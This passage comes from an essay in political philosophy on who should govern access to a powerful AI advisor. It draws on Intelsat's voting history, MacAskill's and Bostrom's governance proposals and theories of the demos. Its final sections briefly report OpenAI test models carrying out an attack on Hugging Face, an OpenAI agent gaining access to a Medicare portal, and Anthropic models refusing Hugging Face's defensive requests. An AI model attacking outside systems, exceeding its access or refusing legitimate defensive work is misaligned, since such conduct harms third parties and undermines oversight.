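| Coerced | On a ban, and on its licence terms if suspension would close hospitals | Only on a ban on rivals | Only on a ban on rivals |
| Normally subject | Doubtful | No | No |
| Dominated | Yes, on the access rules, once it can't realistically refuse the answers | On a ban, and arguably on who reads harvest forecasts first | Only on a ban on rivals |

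L's case is doubtful under normal subjection because the licence applies to its ministries every day but covers only part of their work. A single ban would not make the consortium the regular government of G or N.

Under the domination version, N might also complain that the member upstream could dam their shared river at any time. But that member had this power before anyone built the advisor, and the consortium doesn't control it. On this ground, N could claim at most a say in whether the consortium lets members ask questions whose answers would make the river easier to dam.

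To get a say in the forecast rules, G would have to show that the members' head start amounts to domination, or else rely on the all-affected principle.

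## Votes for those who pay

Under the contribution rule, those who fund or supply the advisor get votes in proportion to what they contribute. A member whose contribution is worth c, out of a total worth C, has c/C of the votes. In the example consortium, A pays 52% of the cost and has 52% of the votes, while G and N pay nothing and have none. The International Monetary Fund weights its members' votes in a broadly similar way.

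The rule has a practical advantage over voting by stake, because an accountant can check payments from the receipts. Contributions in kind are harder to value. If one member makes a chip that nobody else can make, its price partly reflects that member's power to refuse to sell.

### Why funders claim control

Funders can lose their money. Suppose the advisor costs $1 trillion and A, one of ten members, pays 52 percent of it, or $520 billion. If each member had one vote, the other nine could approve a $100 billion extension over A's objection and leave A to pay $52 billion of it. A has a good reason to reject such terms.

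But A can be protected from unwanted bills without controlling everything else. In 1964 the US, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states founded Intelsat to build a global satellite communications system. Its founding agreement, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), required each member to pay its share of an estimated $200 million, but no member had to help pay costs above that total. The consortium could protect A in the same way and still let others vote on who sees the harvest forecasts.

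Risk is also an odd reason to exclude outsiders. A chose to invest, expects a return, and can't lose more than it puts in, while G's people never chose the risk of higher grain prices and get nothing for bearing it. If bearing risk earns people a say, votes should depend on how much they have at stake, and G would get many votes.

Funders may also refuse to pay for something they can't control. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recount in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) that the US kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the first Intelsat talks, partly because it expected them to want one vote per country. But the US later accepted much less control, and many people buy company shares that give them almost no influence, so some funders will apparently settle for a good return.

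A body that funders reject may never exist. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) warns that an AI project run by the United Nations may not suit current power-holders and potential funders. This should worry L, whose hospitals would lose the advisor if A walked away. G would be better off, at least on grain, if nobody built the advisor. G has a reason to accept the consortium only if something worse would replace it, such as an advisor that A ran alone. Even then, G would be accepting A's terms because A refuses to offer better ones, and that refusal doesn't give A a right to those terms.

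### What the taxation slogan supports

The American colonists' slogan "no taxation without representation" supports giving votes to those who pay, but not denying them to everyone else. It means that if a body taxes people, it must represent them. To exclude everyone else, the contribution rule depends on the further claim that a body need not represent people it doesn't tax, which doesn't follow from the slogan. If everyone with a ticket may enter a theatre, the actors may still come in without one. Democracies likewise let people vote when their incomes are too low to tax.

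The slogan doesn't support votes in proportion to payment either. A citizen who pays ten times as much tax as her neighbour still has only one vote.

Taxation is also compulsory, whereas A's government joined the consortium by choice. The slogan fits A's taxpayers better, because they had to supply the money, but they already elect the government that spends it. Among the outsiders, it fits L best, because L pays a licence fee that the consortium sets. At first the fee is an ordinary price, like the price of bread, and paying it doesn't earn L a vote. After ten years of dependence, L can't realistically stop paying, so the fee is much more like a tax. G's people also lose money when grain gets more expensive, but they pay it to grain sellers, not the consortium.

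### How Intelsat's votes changed

The 1964 agreement followed the contribution rule almost exactly. Each member paid a fixed percentage of the costs, called its quota, and had one vote on the governing committee for each percentage point. The US had 61 votes, the UK 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each, and 15 smaller members shared the other 18.4. Ordinary matters required a majority of votes, so the US could decide them alone.

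Fourteen listed matters, including budgets, charges and the type of satellite, needed the votes of the largest member, the US, plus another 12.5. The UK and France together had enough votes to meet this extra requirement, but the UK and Canada did not. For some of these matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed within 60 days. The UK's 8.4 votes were too few, but Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so the Europeans could not block such a decision indefinitely. The agreement also limited new members to a combined 17% and shrank existing members' quotas to make room, which left the US with at least 50.6%.

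These terms were explicitly temporary. The founders promised to negotiate permanent ones that would let every party contribute to general policy. MacAskill and Hadshar describe this promise as the price the US paid for a quick agreement on favourable terms. The permanent rules, in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), came into force in 1973 and divided power among three bodies:

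- The Assembly of Parties gave each state one vote on general policy and on amendments to the agreement.
- The Meeting of Signatories gave one vote to each government or telecommunications body that had invested, and set general rules on access for ground stations and on charges.
- The Board of Governors, which ran the system, kept votes weighted by investment, and each member's investment now followed its actual use of the satellites.

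No governor could cast more than 40% of the Board's votes. Up to five extra seats went to regional groups of at least five members that had no other seat, however little they had invested.

L would have done well under the 1973 rules, because heavy users had to invest and got votes for their investment. G, which doesn't use the advisor, would have had one vote in the Assembly if it had joined. When Intelsat became a private company in 2001, an intergovernmental body called ITSO remained. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) describes how member states voted in 2007 to protect orbital positions that they regard as a common heritage. The vote required a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, regardless of how much each had once invested.

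The consortium could likewise start with votes by payment and promise to revise them later. But Intelsat's founders all expected the American technical lead to shrink, which would give the other members more bargaining power. If the advisor widened A's lead, A would have little reason to renegotiate. Intelsat's members also had less to fight over, because the 1973 agreement required the organisation to offer its satellites to all areas of the world without discrimination. The consortium hasn't settled its access rules, and whoever has the votes can use them to exclude G.

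### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill adapted this history in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Such a system would do work as well as give advice, but its ownership terms could also apply to the advisor. He calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

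The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it more likely that China will join later.

Members' votes would be based on their equity (share of ownership). The US would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Other countries and companies could buy a further 23% in stages, though companies would get no votes. The last 10% would go to countries "in good standing", half of it split equally among them and half by population. If the consortium copied this reserve and all 183 other members of the United Nations qualified, G would get about 0.1% of the equity, too little for a seat on a board that admits only countries with more than 1% of the investment.

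Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and which values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty at the end of the note omits the condition about founders. The nine founders hold 67% of the equity, just over two-thirds, so they could make every major decision without anyone else.

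The draft might give the US even more power than MacAskill intends. If companies bought the whole 23% for sale, and the project counted only equity that carries votes, the US would hold 52 of the 77 voting percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes. It could then make major decisions alone under the draft treaty, though not under the version that also requires the support of two-thirds of the founders. To guard against a US takeover, the proposal gives the leaders of all the founders access to switches that can shut down the data centres. This departs from the contribution rule, because a founder with 1% of the equity has the same access as one with 52%.

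Members would agree not to train frontier models, the most capable ones, outside the project. The draft treaty initially limits training outside the project to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approves and monitors it. Non-members would be in good standing if they had kept to the same limit and had not attacked a member. In return they would get a share of the profits, paid access to some models, trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would exclude all other non-members from AI-related trade.

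This ban is milder than one that threatens to seize equipment. But outsiders that came to depend on AI products, as L does on the advisor, would have a strong claim to a say in the limit and in who counts as in good standing. The draft treaty would let the founders decide both. MacAskill admits that his founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to control by one nation.

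### Who can outvote whom

A's 52% is enough for a simple majority, but under a two-thirds rule A needs another 14.7 percentage points. Any three other members can supply them, since even the three smallest hold 15% together. No two can, since the largest pair holds 13%. Seven of the other nine members must therefore vote against A to block it, while A can block any proposal alone. The member that pays 8% has no more power than one that pays 5%, because A needs three other members whatever their shares.

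Applying the other rules to the same payments, and treating all ten members as founders, gives these results:

| Rule | Whose support A needs | Can the others win without A? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes | Nobody's | No |
| Two-thirds of votes | Any three members | No |
| Two-thirds of votes and of founders | Any six members | No |
| Intelsat's 1964 rule for listed matters | The 8% payer and one other, or three 5% payers | No |
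| Intelsat's 1973 rule for its Board | The 8% payer and three others, or five 5% payers | Yes, if any seven agree |

The other members can defeat A only under the last rule, which cuts A's votes to 40% and divides the excess equally among the other nine. A decision then needs either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they have. With ten governors, one per member, seven of the others could overrule A.

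Supermajority rules also make existing policies harder to change. If the founders start by keeping harvest forecasts private, publishing them takes A and three partners under the two-thirds rule. If they start by publishing the forecasts, A needs three partners to stop publication. A's partners may come to care about G, but G has no votes. These rules protect the smaller payers from A but do not directly protect outsiders.

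### Shares for anyone who can afford them

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model extends the contribution rule to investors worldwide. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to individuals, governments and investment funds, perhaps with a limit such as 20% for any one foreign country. The company's home government would regulate it and could stop unsafe products, so citizens of that country would have a second way to influence it. Bostrom thinks existing property law may hold up better than a new treaty organisation, and that rich and powerful investors would have a reason to defend the arrangement. He also argues that the AI industry already roughly resembles his model.

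The shares need not carry equal votes, so voting power can differ from payment. In Bostrom's illustration, each class has the same right to profits, but a share carries 1, 10 or 1,000 votes depending on its class. Anyone could buy the first class. The others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with the third class going to key parties as founders' shares. If a company issued 900 shares of the first class, 90 of the second and 10 of the third, holders of the third class would own 1% of the company and have about 85% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread.

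Bostrom defends open investment by comparing inequality of influence. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. He estimates a worldwide figure of about 0.96 for a US national project in which every American had equal influence, and 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, so open investment looks slightly more equal. By the same formula, the consortium would score about 0.82 if all 1.5 billion people in the member states had equal influence, but 0.96 if A decided everything. Share ownership is therefore fairer than a consortium that A controls, but less fair than one whose citizens really share control. The comparison also assumes that votes follow ownership, which the special share classes would prevent.

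Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence. A's $520 billion comes to about $1,530 per person. If the average income is $80,000 a year in A and $2,000 in G, this is about 2% of a year's income in A but would be about three-quarters of a year's income in G. If G's people gave up the same percentage of their income as A's, they would raise $3.8 billion and get about 0.4% of the votes. A person in G would make the same sacrifice as a person in A and get one-fortieth of the influence. Counting contributions as a percentage of income would fix this, but A would then lose the control it was paying for.

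Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to invest, and decide democratically how to vote them. This would help G only if someone were willing to spend billions on its behalf. Intelsat's regional seats were cheaper because they gave poor members a place on the Board without requiring them to invest more, though their votes still depended on how much they had invested.

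### People who supplied the data

The advisor needs money, but it would also learn from text and records that people all over the world produced. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a "Right to AI", under which communities would help to govern the AI systems that shape their lives. One of their four arguments is that people create data together in many social settings, while a few organisations collect and own it. They warn of "data enclosure", in which companies sell public knowledge and return nothing to the communities that produced it.

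The contribution rule covers those who supply the advisor as well as those who fund it. N's doctors may have published case reports on the fever whose cure the consortium keeps secret. If the advisor used those reports to find the cure, N helped to discover it and so has a claim to a vote under the rule itself.

The consortium could reply that publishing something lets others learn from it. A medical student learns from textbooks without giving their authors a say in how she treats patients, but she doesn't stop anyone else from learning from the same books. A consortium that banned rival advisors would use everyone's writing while preventing others from using it for the same purpose, so a ban would strengthen the authors' claim.

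The consortium might also point out that one person's text makes no noticeable difference to the advisor. The same is true of one taxpayer's $1,530 in a budget of $1 trillion. A's taxpayers matter because there are 340 million of them. Authors also matter as a group, because nobody could have trained the advisor without their combined work.

Deciding how many votes people should get for their data is much harder, because most of it has no market price. If votes followed the amount of text, A might well gain the most, and farmers in G who have written almost nothing would gain very little. Giving votes for data brings more people into the demos, but it can repeat the contribution rule's bias against the poor.

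Mushkani and colleagues recommend data trusts, bodies that would manage training data, consent and the sharing of benefits. If a trust held 10% of the consortium's votes on behalf of everyone whose work the advisor learned from, A's share would fall from 52% to 46.8%. The trust and the nine other members could then outvote A with 53.2%, but only if they all voted together, so A would normally need just one partner to win. Still, A would no longer be certain of winning, and a funder that insists on 52% would probably refuse this arrangement.

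Outsiders have more bargaining power when they hold data that the advisor still needs. In one of the paper's case studies, Māori communities set their own rules for sharing their language data. G could similarly supply its harvest figures and weather readings only if the consortium published its forecasts to everyone at once. The members could replace some of these records with satellite images, so G's influence would depend on how much worse the forecasts became without its data.

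## The case for a small demos

Some theorists accept that the consortium's decisions affect G but still think G's people should not have votes. David Miller, in his chapter of Bowman's volume, distinguishes having an interest in a decision from having a right to help make it. Job candidates have a lot at stake in who is hired, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Firms that bid for a government contract don't vote on who wins it. Miller thinks affected people can usually demand only that the decision-makers give their interests due consideration. Sometimes they should also be able to put their case in a consultation, and in a few cases they should join the deciding body.

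The comparison fits some of the consortium's decisions. If G and N both want the advisor's 1,000 spare hours, a panel with no stake in wheat or floods could probably divide them more fairly than a vote. The comparison fits the harvest forecasts badly, because the members who decide who sees the forecasts also buy the grain, so they have a stake in the decision.

Miller also points out that a vote may not help the person who gets it. With equal votes, G's people would still lose on grain, and the majority might even harden its position once new voters challenged it. Anyone who wants a larger electorate therefore needs to explain how that electorate would make decisions.

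### Solidarity and trust

People in a democracy have to listen to one another and put up with decisions they voted against. According to the argument from solidarity, they will do this reliably only if they trust each other and feel some common bond, and this bond is much stronger within states than between them. In a demos that crossed borders, each group would vote for its own advantage.

Sarah Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, treats political equality as part of what democracy is, and solidarity as a condition that helps it work. She argues that including everyone affected or coerced would threaten both by making the demos too large and too unstable. She would draw its boundary at the state's territorial borders because the state secures the conditions that make a democracy, is the main place where people feel the solidarity that supports political participation,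 and makes clear which representatives answer to which voters. She also rejects a demos of all humanity under a world state.

If the electorate is unstable because it changes with the subject, some groups can't trade votes. Suppose the members and G vote on harvest forecasts, and the members and N vote on questions about the river. In an ordinary parliament, G's delegates could support N on the river in return for N's support on the forecasts. Here they can't, because each group votes on only one of the subjects. Miller also thinks that a democracy needs a fairly stable demos to make coherent decisions over time, but he doesn't treat existing borders as sacred. He notes that some past changes benefited democracy, typically where the old borders had enclosed people who found it hard to live together.

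The argument from solidarity counts against the existing consortium almost as much as against admitting G. The ten members have 1.5 billion people, and adding G would increase that by less than 7%. If solidarity can survive among 1.5 billion people, the increase in size alone is unlikely to destroy it. The members also work together through a treaty and delegates, which requires their governments to keep agreements but doesn't require their citizens to feel like one people. G's government could keep agreements too.

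Perhaps the founders are old allies and G is not. The founders themselves would then have to judge which states were close enough to join. Abizadeh (2012) raises a related difficulty in *On the Demos and Its Kin*. He argues that theories that trace legitimate power to a people who exist before politics cannot justify both the power and the boundary around the people.

Other theorists think taking part can create solidarity. William Chan (2026), in *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace*, cites Christiano and the philosopher John Rawls for the view that participating as equals gives people a shared identity and a habit of reciprocity. If they are right, the consortium need not wait for trust before it admits G. But solidarity seems likely only if G sometimes wins. If G lost the vote on forecasts every year for ten years, its people would probably trust the members less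 than when they joined. Solidarity would be more likely if G voted on many subjects and was sometimes in the majority, which is a reason against giving it a vote only on grain, the one subject on which it stands alone.

### Speed

Defenders of a small demos can argue that large bodies decide slowly, and that with a dangerous system the harm from delay outweighs any benefit of wider participation. Suppose the advisor's staff discover that a certain wording gets the advisor to explain how to build a pathogen. Every hour of debate gives more people time to use it.

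A body's voting rule affects how much its size slows it down. Suppose each government has a 90% chance of instructing its delegate within a day, independently of the others. If a decision needs every delegate, a body of ten is ready within a day 35% of the time, and a body of 193 almost never is. If it needs only two-thirds of them, the body of ten is ready about 99% of the time and the body of 193 almost always. Speeches are harder to speed up. At ten minutes each, ten delegates finish in under two hours, while 193 take 32 hours.

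The argument from speed also favors having fewer than ten members. A could decide faster alone than with nine partners, and A's president could decide faster than A's parliament. Anyone who would exclude G for the sake of speed has to explain why the same reason doesn't exclude the other nine.

A better response to emergencies is to separate urgent operating decisions from slow rule-making. Officers on duty could switch off part of the advisor at once, under rules that a wider body had debated for months. The suspension could lapse after 14 days unless the wider body confirmed it. Outsiders could help write the access rules without 193 delegates having to be consulted during an emergency.

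This answers the argument only in part, because the officers would still decide what counted as an emergency. Stopping the advisor can also be risky. Once L depended on it, a 14-day suspension could close L's hospitals before anyone had reviewed the decision. Review also comes too late for some decisions. If an officer lets a member see a harvest forecast and the member buys grain, a later ruling against the officer won't lower the price that G has paid. And if the advisor improves quickly, rules that took six months to write may not cover what it can do by then.

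Speed also matters if the consortium has rivals. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann, in *How to really democratize AI*, describes a common belief that large technology companies alone should make decisions about AI, because only they have the knowledge, money and speed to beat non-democratic competitors. She wants the public to question the idea of an arms race instead of accepting it as a reason to hurry.

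Wider participation could even help. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that democratic processes make possible political moves that may reduce the risks of a race. Outsiders with a real say in the advisor would have less reason to build their own, and the consortium would then have less reason to rush. This would do little to restrain a rival that wanted to dominate, but it could matter for states like G that mainly want not to be shut out.

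### Secrecy

Some facts about the advisor would be dangerous if leaked, such as the weak points in its safeguards. Voters can't judge what they know nothing about, so a larger electorate seems to require sharing secrets with more people. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak a year is 4.9% if five people from each of the ten members know the secret, and 62% if five people from each of 193 states know it. Adding only five people from G to the ten members' 50 would raise the chance from 4.9% to 5.4%, so the argument is much stronger against including every state than against including G.

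It also assumes that people can't help to govern the advisor without learning its secrets. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four meanings of the phrase: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, shared profits, and shared governance. These aims can conflict, and Seger and colleagues warn against equating democratisation with easier access. People who share in governance may well vote to restrict use. G's people could vote to stop anyone asking how to make a pathogen more contagious, and they wouldn't need to see the answer first. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* similarly treats a fair and equal procedure for collective decisions as central to democracy, and access as only a small part of it.

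Secrecy is a harder problem when voters need to know how staff apply a rule. An electorate could approve a rule that withholds dangerous answers, but it couldn't check whether staff had honestly classified N's fever cure as dangerous without seeing the withheld answers. A few inspectors chosen by outsiders could see them with little added risk of a leak, but everyone else would have to trust the inspectors' findings.

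Harvest forecasts don't need this kind of protection, because the head start that secrecy gives members is no reason for anyone else to support it. If publishing the forecasts would cause panic buying, that would also be a reason to withhold them from the members' own grain agencies.

### Competence

Most people cannot tell whether a filter on the advisor's answers will work, so, according to the argument from competence, their votes would make decisions about the filter worse. Chan notes that theorists who expect larger groups to decide better usually assume that participants are at least modestly competent or that experts guide the discussion.

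Condorcet's jury theorem shows how much this standard can matter. Suppose 10,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question of fact, each judging it independently. If each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 49% chance, that falls to about 2%. Real voters are less independent than this, because one rumour can mislead millions of them.

G's people could meet the standard on one question and fall below it on another. They probably know little about filters, but they know better than anyone in A what a late grain shipment does to a family in G. Citizens of the member states don't know much about filters either, so disqualifying people for ignorance would exclude most of the 1.5 billion along with the 6.7 billion and leave the engineers in charge. That would commit the expert/boss fallacy, and engineers have no special skill at choosing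 whose food shortages the advisor should guard against.

Zimmermann concedes that democratic publics can be slow, change course suddenly and ignore scientific advice. She still thinks control by corporate boards and technology elites is worse, and that good decisions about AI need value judgements as well as technical knowledge. She doesn't expect everyone to become an expert. Journalists and activists can explain the choices without being experts themselves, if they know what is being decided. Her example is police software from the US company Palantir, which several German states use. Hesse calls it HessenData and Bavaria calls it VeRA, which hides its origin. She thinks citizens have had too little informed debate about whether they want it. People in G who had never heard that members read the forecasts first would be in a similar position, and telling them would be a better remedy than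 deciding for them.

Her comparison supports outsiders less than it appears to, because the consortium, unlike a corporate board, may answer to its own members' voters. The argument therefore also depends on the consortium not answering to G's voters.

Another reply to the argument from competence, one that goes back to John Stuart Mill, is that people learn to judge political questions by helping to decide them. Chan doubts that this requires an equal vote, since people can now learn about AI by using widely available tools. The advisor might teach voters better than any newspaper could, but the consortium would then control what they knew when they voted on how to run the advisor.

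### Himmelreich's five objections

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes a particular kind of democratisation, in which more people become more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, makes five objections to it:

1. It rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer to a demand for legitimation.
2. It is redundant, because it overlaps with existing governance structures.
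3. It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
4. It is morally short-sighted, so it produces popular oversights and moral problems of its own.
5. It is the wrong kind of response, in theory and in practice, to the injustices that motivate it.

The first two arguments have less force against the consortium than against an ordinary company. A company that sells one chatbot among many may not need to justify itself to the whole public, but a consortium that banned rival advisors and enforced the ban would need to justify it to everyone under the ban. Wielinga and Buijsman reply to the redundancy argument that existing law leaves many choices open. G hardly needs that reply, because it has no governance structure for a new one to overlap with.

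The objection about resources is stronger. If a billion adults each spent two hours a year studying the access rules, they would use 2 billion hours, a year's full-time work for a million people. People with several jobs or no internet connection would find this hardest, so the better-off might end up with more influence. An assembly of 500 people chosen by lot, meeting for ten days, would need about 40,000 hours.

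The consortium could also be morally short-sighted. If G joined the electorate, its people might vote with the members to keep N's fever cure secret, perhaps hoping to share the profits from selling it. The larger demos would then wrong N with more democratic backing than the smaller one had. On the fifth objection, a hungry family in G might prefer cheap grain to a vote, but the members would still decide whether to sell it to them.

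Himmelreich would democratise AI by making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. This could work well inside a member state, but it might backfire for G. If A's grain agency became more responsive to A's voters, who like cheap food, it would have more reason to buy early.

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to this kind of scepticism in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They identify eight "traps", arguments against democratising AI that seem plausible at first but rest on misconceptions. They also observe that people still disagree about what democratising AI means and whether it is desirable. Himmelreich's case shows why the first disagreement matters, because he rejects mass participation but supports more democratic administration, which someone else might also call democratising AI. Zimmermann and colleagues allow that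 democratisation may well have drawbacks. They conclude that nobody should dismiss it too early, which leaves open how large the demos should be.

### From a company to the consortium

Chan judges who should take part in a company's decisions about AI by whether the decisions affect them, whether they have solidarity with one another, whether they are subject to the company's authority, and what effects including them would have. He concludes that companies may reserve an equal say in research and internal oversight for their employees.

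Chan reasons that people outside a company often meet the first test but not the other three. They don't share the employees' interests and culture, and the company can't give them orders, whereas employees have little room to disobey unless they are prepared to be sidelined or leave. Chan also sees no good reason to think that giving outsiders an equal say would produce better decisions. Companies may still consult outsiders, but he thinks this is so uncontroversial that calling it democratisation adds little.

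The consortium's outsiders do better on these tests than a company's do:

| Test | People outside a company | L, once dependent | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected by the decisions | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Solidarity with those who decide | Weak | Doubtful | Weak |
| Subject to their authority | Generally not | Yes, on the licence terms | Only on a ban on rivals |
| An equal say would improve decisions | Chan sees no good reason to think so | Plausibly, on suspensions | Plausibly, on harvest forecasts |

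L resembles an employee more than a customer, and the consortium's near-monopoly may make it harder for L to leave than for an employee who can look for another job. Chan's own tests therefore support something close to an equal say for L on the licence. They give G a weaker claim, except on a ban.

It is also unclear who the consortium's "employees" would be. If they are its staff, Chan's argument would exclude A's citizens along with G's. If they are the member states' 1.5 billion people, most of them have never dealt with the consortium or taken an order from it, so they have hardly more solidarity or subjection than L's ministries.

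Chan's conclusion applies to the technical work. Outsiders don't need an equal vote on how engineers train the advisor or test a filter, any more than a company's customers do. It applies much less well to the access rules, because Chan relies on a check outside the company. He worries that employees might agree unanimously to put profit before ethics, and that a democratic workplace would make such a choice look more legitimate. He therefore argues that a democratic state, which represents the wider public, must be able to hold the company to account. The ten members could also agree unanimously to keep the forecasts for themselves, but no democratic state has the power to make them answer to G.

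## Who had a say over access to the strongest AI systems in 2026

In 2026, companies and governments decided who could use the most capable AI systems, what those systems would refuse to do, and who would be warned if one caused damage. No group of states owned a superhuman advisor. Goodin's universal reading of the all-affected principle, which would give virtually everyone in the world a vote, is little help in comparing these decisions because they all fall short of it. Comparing them requires a version that can identify which affected people had no say in a particular decision.

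### Koenig-Archibugi's test

Koenig-Archibugi (2016), in *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics*, accepts Goodin's reasoning but not the conclusion that everyone should vote on everything. His main point is that earlier decisions limit later ones. The founders of an organisation may confine it to a few subjects, or give it so little money that it can't affect most people much. He therefore reads "any possible agenda" as any agenda that other decisions have left possible.

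Suppose the consortium first reserves the advisor's 1,000 spare hours for plant diseases and then chooses which disease to study. The second decision can affect G's wheat but not N's floods, so N has a claim to a say only in the first, which ruled out the flood model. On this reading, nearly everyone should have a say in what the advisor is for, and far fewer people should have a say in each later decision.

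This works only if the limit holds. If the members can lift the reservation with the same vote that picks the disease, the flood model is still a possible result and N keeps its claim. Koenig-Archibugi seems to agree, since he tells researchers to identify affected groups by tracking the power that decision-makers could exercise over them.

He sorts global policy-making into four kinds of decision: framing something as a problem, choosing or creating a body to deal with it, adopting policies within that body, and carrying them out. For the last three, a researcher should ask whom the decision affects most, given what others have already decided, and how far those people control the decision-makers. They may do so by voting, choosing representatives, holding decision-makers to account afterwards, or arguing a case before them. Framing is harder to study because it is often impossible to say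 who controls it.

Koenig-Archibugi tried the test on child labour. Most policy follows the view that governments should abolish children's work, partly by punishing employers. He interviewed about 60 parents in four Indian villages that had received help from a project of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. Their priorities included schools where teachers turned up and didn't discriminate against poor or low-caste children. Consulting these parents on how to run the project would not have changed the earlier choice to pursue abolition. He found significant deficits in all four kinds of decision and stresses that including people late doesn't make up for excluding them earlier.

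The test also partly answers Lagerspetz's objection that nobody can measure how close an institution comes to universal inclusion. Koenig-Archibugi only has to compare two bodies that face similar constraints, one of which involves many more of the people it affects.

### Who could use Astra's full cyber capabilities

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, rated its new model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to give these capabilities first to a small group of testers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the group included the US government, but OpenAI declined to name the other organisations.

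OpenAI had expected to widen access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. By the end of November, however, according to OpenAI's help page, Astra refused fewer security requests only for organisations that also had approval for a stricter tier, Daybreak Red, which was closed to individuals. Governments could apply to Daybreak, but OpenAI decided whom to approve, and buying a contract did not guarantee access. For an earlier cyber model, governments had gone through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). A state that wanted Astra to help protect its hospitals was therefore in much the same position as L with its licence.

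The decision about access affected far more people than the applicants. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security research. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* gives the company's own figures, which outsiders had done little to verify. By those figures, the model helped develop attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the core of Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. OpenAI sent 304 critical findings, with proposed repairs, to the people who maintain the software. Outsiders can gain from a restricted system, since those repairs protect hospitals that never applied for access, but OpenAI chose what to look for and what to report first.

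OpenAI defends the tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* by arguing that defenders need these tools before attackers can use similar ones at scale. This is a good reason not to give everyone access, but it does not justify one company writing the rule alone, since people can help decide who gets a dangerous tool without getting it themselves.

Under Koenig-Archibugi's test, the largest gap in who had a say came before anyone applied for access. OpenAI wrote the framework that defines "Critical", judged its own model against it, designed the tiers and ruled on each request. An approved organisation could at least argue its case at the last stage, but a hospital that had never heard of Daybreak had no part in any stage. OpenAI also offered a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, but it still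 chooses who qualifies.

### Outsiders who were heard afterwards

Access rules don't cover every way a system can affect outsiders. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI didn't find out for a week. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, but the models refused the requests as too risky, so the company turned to an open Chinese model. OpenAI then paused new training for two weeks and isolated its test environments more strictly.

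The attack changed how OpenAI worked, but Hugging Face had no say in the arrangements that had failed. Rules about customers wouldn't have protected it, because the attackers weren't customers. Hugging Face's safety depended on how OpenAI chose to contain its own tests.

Australians were in a similar position when an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A parliamentary hearing followed. Hearings can force a company to explain itself in public, so they count as one of Koenig-Archibugi's forms of control, holding decision-makers to account afterwards. But the people who depend on Medicare had no influence beforehand over how OpenAI ran the agent, and they cannot vote out the management of a company in San Francisco.

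Australia still has more leverage over OpenAI than G would have over the consortium, because OpenAI sells products there that parliament can regulate. G has never consulted the advisor, so its parliament would have nothing to regulate.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole process. The government appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet to set standards themselves.

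The signatories wrote that they wanted a positive future "for the American people and the world" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), but nobody signed on behalf of the rest of the world. The auditors report to a committee of the company they audit, and the commitments don't mention who should have access to a model. The signatories framed the problem as how each company should control its own technology, so the accord doesn't address the complaint of a state in L's position.

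### Why companies cannot supply legitimacy

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Erman and Furendal (2024) argue that good AI governance depends on procedure as well as results, so it matters who signed even if the controls work. They argue that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks important properties it would need to be legitimate.

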